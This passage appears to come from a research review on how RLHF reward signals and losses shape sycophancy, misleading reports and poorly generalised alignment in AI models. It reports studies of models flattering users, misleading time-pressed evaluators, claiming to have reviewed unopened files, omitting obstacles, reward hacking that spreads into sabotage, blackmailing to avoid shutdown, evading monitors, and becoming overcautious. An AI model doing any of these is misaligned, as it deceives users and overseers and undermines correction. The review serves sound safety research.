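Some forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. But the model was already sycophantic when that stage began, so the reward model can't be the only cause.

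A 2026 re-examination, *From Preference Data to Personalization*, narrows the case against preference data. It scored answers from HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment with a grader that accounts for whether the user's claim is valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. It also cites Cheng and colleagues, who found more social sycophancy in preferred answers than in rejected ones across four datasets, again with small differences.

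This is a fair correction to the idea that raters simply reward flattery, but a reward model trained on their ratings could still learn to favour agreement too broadly. Suppose users are right in nine conversations out of ten, and raters properly reward agreement in those nine. A reward model that adds half a point for agreement in every conversation would fit most of the data well, but in the tenth it would push the language model to agree with a user who is wrong. Small average differences can also have large effects, as the 55 per cent example shows.

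### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update within days because it was too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI acknowledged that this could be a safety problem for people with mental health difficulties.

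The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial separately, together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A made-up example shows how easily a mixture of rewards can change direction. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 0.3 above a flattering one, while user ratings score the flattering answer 0.7 higher. If user ratings make up a share w of the total reward, the frank answer's lead is

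0.3(1 − w) − 0.7w = 0.3 − w

In both cases below, β = 0.1 and the reference model gives the two answers equal probability. At w = 0.1 the frank answer leads by 0.2, and the trained model flatters 12 per cent of the time. At w = 0.4 the flattering answer leads by 0.1, and the trained model flatters 73 per cent of the time. Only w changes between the two cases, while the loss and each scorer's ratings of the answers stay the same.

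OpenAI's pre-release checks did not stop the update. The offline evaluations looked good, but none of them tracked sycophancy. In an A/B test, a small group of users seemed to like the new model, but this was hardly independent evidence, since the model had been trained partly on user approval. Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway, a decision it later called wrong.

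OpenAI's account is unusually candid but doesn't isolate the cause of the sycophancy. OpenAI doesn't report how the reward signals were weighted or how the model behaved without the new signal. OpenAI also says that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the sycophancy worse.

### Errors that become more convincing

A convincing error is harder for a rater to recognise than flattery, because the rater believes the answer is right. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF makes such errors harder to catch. They used programming problems and questions about long passages, both with known correct answers. People had 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether an answer was correct, and the researchers compared their verdicts on a model's output before and after RLHF.

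RLHF made the models better at convincing these evaluators but no better at the tasks. The false positive rate (the share of wrong answers that people accepted as right) rose by 24.1 percentage points on the questions and 18.3 on the programs.

When answering questions, the trained model defended wrong answers with invented or selectively chosen evidence. On the programming task, it wrote partly wrong programs that passed all the evaluators' tests. These programs were also less readable and contained fewer of the common errors that people usually look for. The experiment used standard training methods and nobody had instructed the models to deceive, whereas earlier work used brittle rewards designed to be gamed.

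If human approval is the reward, a rise in the share of wrong answers that raters accept weakens later training. Suppose raters accept 90 per cent of right answers and 40 per cent of wrong ones. The average reward for a right answer is then 0.5 higher than for a wrong one. If raters come to accept 64 per cent of wrong answers, the gap falls to 0.26. Training has removed the errors that raters can see, and it now corrects the rest about half as strongly. This weakening comes from the scores, so a different gradient profile would not reverse it, though it is easy to mistake for saturation.

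The evaluators worked under tight time limits, and the models were small by current standards, with about 7 billion parameters. People with more time, or with tools for running the programs on many inputs, would catch more errors. But stronger models produce work that takes much longer than ten minutes to check.

### Omitted bad news in 2026

Recent models show a similar contrast between visible and less visible faults. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was much less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take improper actions in realistic browsing and workplace settings, such as making unauthorised transactions or bypassing controls. In November, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the new models took even fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks and scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But in two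 tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

A grader can find an unauthorised transaction from the record it leaves, but a sentence missing from a final report leaves no such record, and the report may read better without it. The results are therefore consistent with graders catching visible faults more reliably.

They do not establish that this is the cause, because OpenAI has not published the training losses or the rewards. The September system card says only that reinforcement learning teaches the models to reason, and that alignment improvements ranged from the pre-training data to grading. Other explanations are possible. For example, OpenAI advertises the new models as needing fewer output tokens, and a model that has learned to write shorter reports might leave out bad news along with other details.

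The good results on workplace tasks also call for some caution. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing when it was being tested. He expects such tests to become more misleading over time, so he reads similar scores as a sign of decline.

OpenAI found that adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions, so the models can evidently report an obstacle when instructed to. Sampling can therefore produce honest reports, whereas it would not produce refusals from a model that only ever gives harmful answers. Reinforcement learning could make honest reports more common if the grader rewarded them.

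The problem affects agents from more than one company. In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 agents to review collections of code or documents in five scenarios, and compared each final report with the record of what the agent had done. In two thirds of the runs, the agent left some of the files unopened. In about four fifths of those runs, it did not tell the user, and often claimed to have read everything. Slightly more than half of all runs therefore ended in a misleading report.

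Runs that overclaimed their coverage missed planted defects almost twice as often as runs that covered every file. Letting an agent delegate to subagents increased the number of files it covered but did not fix the misleading reports, so being better able to do the work does not by itself make an agent report it honestly.

### A reward model can be accurate and still teach badly

If scores are the problem, a more accurate reward model may not be enough to fix it. Accuracy usually means the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the better answer higher. Even with a perfectly accurate reward model, the model being trained learns slowly if the scores have too little spread, and Razin and colleagues prove that this slows gains in true quality as well as in the measured reward.

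Suppose a user asks for an opinion of a weak business plan, and a model has four equally likely answers. Two reward models score these answers. The first ranks all six pairs correctly but gives the answers nearly equal scores. The second spreads the scores widely but gets one pair wrong because it scores the flattering answer highest.

| Answer | True quality | Score from reward model 1 | Score from reward model 2 |
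|---|---|---|---|
| Frank, with useful advice | 4 | 0.03 | 2 |
| Flattering, with useful advice | 3 | 0.02 | 3 |
| Vague | 2 | 0.01 | −1 |
| Insulting | 1 | 0.00 | −2 |

At the first step, true quality rises 160 times as fast under the second reward model, even though that model is only 83 per cent accurate. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the first reward model raises average quality from 2.5 to no more than 2.62, however long training lasts. The second raises it to 3, and the trained model then flatters the user in almost every reply.

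A developer who looked only at average quality would choose the second reward model. Rudeness and vagueness would disappear, but flattery would rise from a quarter of answers to nearly all of them. Overall accuracy and spread are therefore not enough for subtle faults. The developer also needs to know which answer the reward model scores higher when two answers differ in a particular fault, and by how much.

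Razin and colleagues point out that the spread also depends on the language model, so a benchmark that ranks reward models without reference to a language model isn't enough to choose between them. The spread can also change during a training run. Once the language model has stopped writing vague and insulting replies, most of the second reward model's spread is gone, and only the pair of replies it ranks wrongly is left.

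### Better raters, written criteria and AI checkers

Careful raters can reverse the sign of a reward gap even when they are a minority. Suppose raters who check the answers always prefer the right one, and the rest prefer a convincing wrong one 60 per cent of the time. The right answer wins a majority once more than a sixth of the raters check. Adding more raters who don't check would only make the estimate of the wrong preference more precise.

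The results of Wen and colleagues suggest that training moves a model towards the errors its raters overlook, so raters who do well at the start may do worse later. They would need to judge fresh answers from the current model, and someone would need to check a sample of those answers by a slower method.

Sharma and colleagues used the Claude 2 reward model to select answers from a large set of samples, and it selected fewer sycophantic ones when its input included an explicit request for truthful answers. The reward model could evidently distinguish truthful answers from sycophantic ones to some extent, but its ordinary scores gave truth too little weight.

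A criterion such as "penalise agreement" would be too crude, because agreement is a fault only when the user's claim is invalid. A grader like the one in *From Preference Data to Personalization* has to assess the claim first, so its knowledge of the subject limits how accurately it can identify flattery.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised changes to training and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy. In a longer account, the company added sycophancy evaluations to its release process and made behavioural faults grounds for blocking a launch. Neither post reports how well these changes worked. An evaluation before release could have stopped the April update, but it does not change the training gradient.

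The most direct recent evidence comes from MiRL, which starts training attempts just before a known fault and uses a judge model to withhold the reward for false claims about tests. These claims fell by more than half, compared with only a slight fall in the agent rewarded solely for passing the tests. Because MiRL also changed the starting points, the difference cannot be attributed to the judge alone, but reinforcement learning did reduce a subtle fault once the reward took it into account.

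The check that Smyth and colleagues used could serve the same purpose. A grader cannot tell from the final report alone whether an agent opened every file. If it is also given the record of the agent's actions, it can count the files opened without having to make fine judgements about honesty.

AI checkers also miss some failures, and training a model against a checker may teach it to exploit those gaps. Mowshowitz notes that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Persuasive wording is less likely to sway checks against files, logs and test results than a judge's impression of a text, but those checks cover few kinds of flattery or bad advice.

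### Whether the loss or the label is the bottleneck

A stronger loss helps only if the labels already favour the better response. Multiplying every reward by 100 under the same KL penalty cuts the first kind of flattery in the first table (gap 0.05) from 38 per cent to almost zero, but raises the second kind (gap −0.05) from 62 per cent to almost 100 per cent. Reducing β, or training for longer without a penalty, also reduces the first kind and increases the second.

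The other losses are just as vulnerable to rater errors. If a rater marks the flattering answer as preferred, DPO starts by pushing the model towards flattery with the usual initial gradient weight of β/2, and supervised training on that answer teaches the model to flatter. Even a correct label may have little effect in DPO when the two answers are nearly identical.

The loss can still be the limiting factor when a scorer reliably ranks the sound answer first, but only by a tiny amount. Rescaling the rewards would then be easy and effective, and a developer can test for this case by having experts compare answers that differ only in the fault. But the signal favoured or accepted the fault in the reward model's worst misconceptions, in the approval of wrong answers that Wen and colleagues measured and, by OpenAI's own account, in the GPT-4o update. The label is the main limiting factor for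 flattery and convincing errors. It is the most likely one for omitted bad news too, though nobody outside OpenAI can confirm that for GPT-6.2 without details of the model's training.

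## Misbehaviour in situations the training prompts do not cover

Some misbehaviour is never labelled because no training prompt elicits it. No loss acts on it directly, so it changes only if training on other prompts generalises to it. For this reason, disguised requests in Jain and colleagues' artificial task still elicited misbehaviour after training with any of the three losses. Misbehaviour that the model rarely samples is a different problem, because drawing more samples from the same prompts would eventually produce it.

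A developer can distinguish missing data from saturation by writing a few prompts for the new situation, adding good answers and computing the supervised weight on them without training. A weight near one suggests missing data, because the loss would have pushed the model strongly toward these answers had they been in the training set.

### From cheating on tests to sabotage

Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) describes the best-known case. Reward hacking means earning a reward without doing the task, for example by making a program exit before its tests run. Anthropic gave a model hints about such tricks and trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks where the tricks worked. The model learned to cheat, but it also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious actors and reasoned about harmful goals, which the training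 had not rewarded. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to broad misbehaviour "emergent misalignment".

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reproduced the effect in the open model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, using GRPO on 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong, so honest solutions failed. Within 24 steps, the models that discovered how to cheat were doing so almost every time. As the cheating began, their scores rose on misalignment evaluations that included framing a colleague for a crime and blackmailing someone to stop a monitoring system. Scores did not rise this way in runs that never learned to cheat.

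### What chat-style RLHF left behind

Anthropic then trained its model with RLHF on chat-style prompts. The model looked aligned in chat tests but still misbehaved in agent tasks, where a model uses tools and takes several steps on its own. If none of the RLHF prompts puts the model in charge of a codebase, the reward model never scores the sabotage. Once the chat answers are all good, the gradient shrinks, so longer training on the same prompts adds little.

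In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied the same pattern with supervised training. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code, which makes it misbehave in unrelated conversations, and tried to repair it with ordinary helpful chat data. They tested it on eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, asking each one both plainly and with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which resembles the insecure-code data.

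| Training data | Misaligned answers, plain question | Misaligned answers, Python format |
|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code mixed with chat | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% insecure code mixed with chat | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 chat examples | about 0.1% | 0.41% |

In the mixed runs, the models' answers to plain questions showed almost no sign of a problem. A model can fit both the insecure code and the chat data by behaving one way in coding contexts and the opposite way elsewhere. Training on a dataset of recipes had a similar result. When a fifth of the recipes were fish dishes with poisonous ingredients, the model answered ordinary questions normally, but 8.7 per cent of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

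Training on chat afterwards worked far better than mixing. Dubiński and colleagues stress that misaligned answers were still more common with the coding cue, but the rate was only 0.41 per cent, or about ten answers out of 2,400, so the repair had mostly carried over to the Python format. However, an agent task differs from ordinary chat much more than an oddly formatted question does. The Anthropic result is therefore better evidence that chat training can leave misbehaviour uncorrected in situations it does not cover.

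### Changing what the cheating means

Inoculation prompting was the most reliable remedy in Anthropic's study. During training, the developer tells the model in the prompt that the unwanted behaviour is acceptable in this case. The model still learns to cheat on the coding tasks, but this no longer leads to broader misbehaviour. Jose and Stastny got the same result on Llama, where models trained this way scored about as well as models that had never learned to cheat. They note that inoculation prompting had no measurable benefit for the models tested in another replication.

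The instruction does not change the reward for cheating, and at any given rate of cheating GRPO applies the same gradient weights with or without it. Yet training with the instruction has a very different effect on behaviour in other situations, which a developer could not predict from the gradient weights alone.

Inoculation also has gaps. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, with an instruction to do so. When they repeated the instruction at test time, 21.6 per cent of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6 per cent if GPT-4.1 had written them. The second figure is more relevant to reinforcement learning, which also trains a model on its own outputs.

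Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate a model in advance by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model came to describe reward hacking favourably, even in debates designed to make it reverse its position. After the same reinforcement learning, however, it was more misaligned than models not trained on the documents. Its four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on the combined measure of misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the five ordinary runs. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create a new association but do not easily override an existing one, such as the link between cheating and bad character.

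In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), training on a different corpus, which combined several kinds of unsafe behaviour, did keep misalignment close to its minimum in every later reinforcement-learning run on a single task. Inoculation prompting failed in at least one run. Narrower corpora, such as one about misuse alone, only slowed the spread of misalignment. Inoculating a model in advance is therefore possible, but what the model says about a behaviour is a poor guide to whether the inoculation has worked.

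### Training on advice instead of the test

Anthropic's released models had the same gap. In fictional tests, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that this was largely because safety training had not covered such behaviour, after also considering whether safety training had rewarded it or whether it had spread from other training. Nearly all the safety data was chat without tools. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) similarly found that models that refused certain prompts in text-only chat committed violations on the same prompts once they had tools.

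Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, both old models by late 2026. They tested how often a model misbehaved in scenarios that gave it an opportunity to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Anthropic had pre-trained both models before it published the blackmail scenario, so their pre-training data could not have described the test. The researchers fine-tuned Sonnet 4 with the supervised loss on different datasets.

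| Training data | Tokens | Misaligned in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, the model's own good answers | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, answers with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

For the second row, a judge removed every transcript in which the model misbehaved. The roughly 10,000 that remained all showed the right behaviour in situations very similar to the test, but training on them reduced the rate of misbehaviour by only a third. For the third row, the researchers added an instruction about ethics and openness when sampling the answers, then deleted it before training. With the instruction, the answers explained why the model would not cheat or sabotage.

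The advice data is much less like the test. A user describes a dilemma and asks what to do, and the model gives a considered reply. The user, rather than the model, might break the rules, and the model has no tools and takes no action. Training on this data matched the best result from the test-like data with 1/28 as many tokens.

The two approaches differed more on a broader automated audit of misaligned behaviour, where the model trained on advice scored best overall and training on test-like dilemmas did not reduce misalignment. Released models differ similarly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not received that training. These two models differ in many other ways, so the controlled comparison on Sonnet 4 is stronger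 evidence.

### Were the reasons responsible?

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that explaining why an action is right works better than only demonstrating it. The gradient profile suggests a second explanation for part of the result. When a model trains on its own answers and a filter removes the bad ones, the average gradient is that of

−log(1 − p)

where p is the model's chance of misbehaving on the prompt. The rest cancels out, because the model already writes each kind of good answer at the right relative rate. In the two-answer model, the weight is then p. If the model misbehaved on the training dilemmas about as often as in the test, the weight started at only 0.22 and shrank as the model improved. Answers written under an extra instruction are less likely without it, so their tokens get more weight.

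This can't be the whole explanation. The advice answers also came from a model with an extra instruction, and Claude rewrote each one to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without the rewriting step, the trained model misbehaved in 19 per cent of cases instead of about 1 per cent. The quality of the answers evidently mattered, although rewriting also moved them further from what the model would have written itself. Recording the average gradient weight for each dataset would help separate the two effects.

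When the training prompts leave out a kind of situation, the model that scores the answers may also judge that situation badly. Kutasov and colleagues tried filtering the dilemmas with the preference model from their RLHF, and this worked even worse than filtering with the ordinary judge. They think the preference model was poor at recognising good behaviour in such situations. Adding agent prompts to RLHF would therefore not have been enough if the same model had scored the answers.

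Training on documents about the constitution, together with stories of AI systems behaving well, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. The benefit of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning on harmless behaviour. Adding tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to the chat-based reinforcement learning also made the model improve faster on the test, even though the tools were never useful for the request.

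Anthropic has used these methods on every production model since Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues do not expect the methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in tasks that reward cheating, which was the starting point of the 2025 study. They also have no systematic evidence on how the methods work as models get larger.

### Mixed results elsewhere

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports much less success with stories. OpenAI trained a model about the size of its o4-mini on 340 million tokens of documents about AI systems choosing well, and a second copy on documents about systems choosing badly. It then trained both on mathematics and coding. The first model gave better answers than the second to multiple-choice questions like those the documents were based on. The two scored about the same on most chat tests, and neither's average score on the agent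 tests differed significantly from that of a model trained without such documents.

The difference between OpenAI's and Anthropic's results may come from the training that followed the documents. OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the documents' effect, while Anthropic went on to train its models with reinforcement learning for harmlessness. The documents also differed, in that Anthropic's included extended discussion of values and stories that narrated how a character reached a decision.

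In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) of Anthropic writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also mentions incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. This is an insider's judgement rather than an experimental result, but it concerns much newer models than *Teaching Claude Why* does.

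There is also evidence on the other side. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods to correct ten known faults, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also improved behaviour on a benchmark not used in development and in multi-turn audits. However, all ten faults already had public benchmarks, so people had already thought to cover these situations.

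The effects of training directly on agent tasks can also carry over to new ones. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) used 144 simulated tasks, most of them legitimate requests that could go wrong, such as freeing disk space without deleting important files. Four open models scored poorly despite their earlier safety training, because they tended to act at the first opportunity without checking. DPO on half the tasks made them much safer on the other half, and 84 per cent of the gain remained after a later round of DPO for helpfulness.

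That second round measured its margin relative to the already safe model, which would have helped preserve the gain. The models also became less helpful as they became safer, even though the training data included agents that were both safe and helpful. They may have learned general caution more than how to recognise danger.

### How far an update carries

The two-answer model can show an effect that the gradient weight does not capture. Suppose a model misbehaves half the time both in chat and in agent tasks, and supervised training on chat alone reduces the chat rate to 0.1 per cent, which lowers the log-odds of misbehaving in chat by 6.9 nats. Let κ be the fraction of each change in log-odds that carries over to agent tasks, and assume for simplicity that κ is constant.

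| κ | Misbehaviour in agent tasks after chat training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 3% |
| 0.1 | 33% |
| 0 | 50% |
| −0.1 | 67% |

The weights on the chat examples are identical in every row. They determine which examples drive the update and when it fades, but κ depends on how the network represents the two situations, which the loss formula does not specify.

κ can also be negative. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B leaked information or blackmailed people more often in agent tests after it was fine-tuned on harmless examples of tool use. The rate rose to 15.5 per cent with one dataset and to 7.3 per cent with another, ToolACE.

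A low κ is a bigger problem once the loss saturates. At κ = 0.1, chat training must lower the chat log-odds by another 6.9 nats to bring the agent rate from 33 to 20 per cent. This takes about a thousand times as much training as the first 6.9 nats, because the supervised weight in chat is now only 0.001. A single agent example would change the agent log-odds more than 3,000 times as much as a chat example at that point. A loss that saturates later would narrow this difference, but it would also keep changing chat answers that are already good.

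Similarity between prompts does not reliably predict κ. On the broader audit, training on advice to people transferred better than training on dilemmas that closely resembled the blackmail test. Developers therefore have to measure transfer on situations kept out of training. Once they train on cases like the test, a low score on it gives little evidence about behaviour in other situations, and Kutasov and colleagues warn that this makes the remaining misalignment harder to detect.
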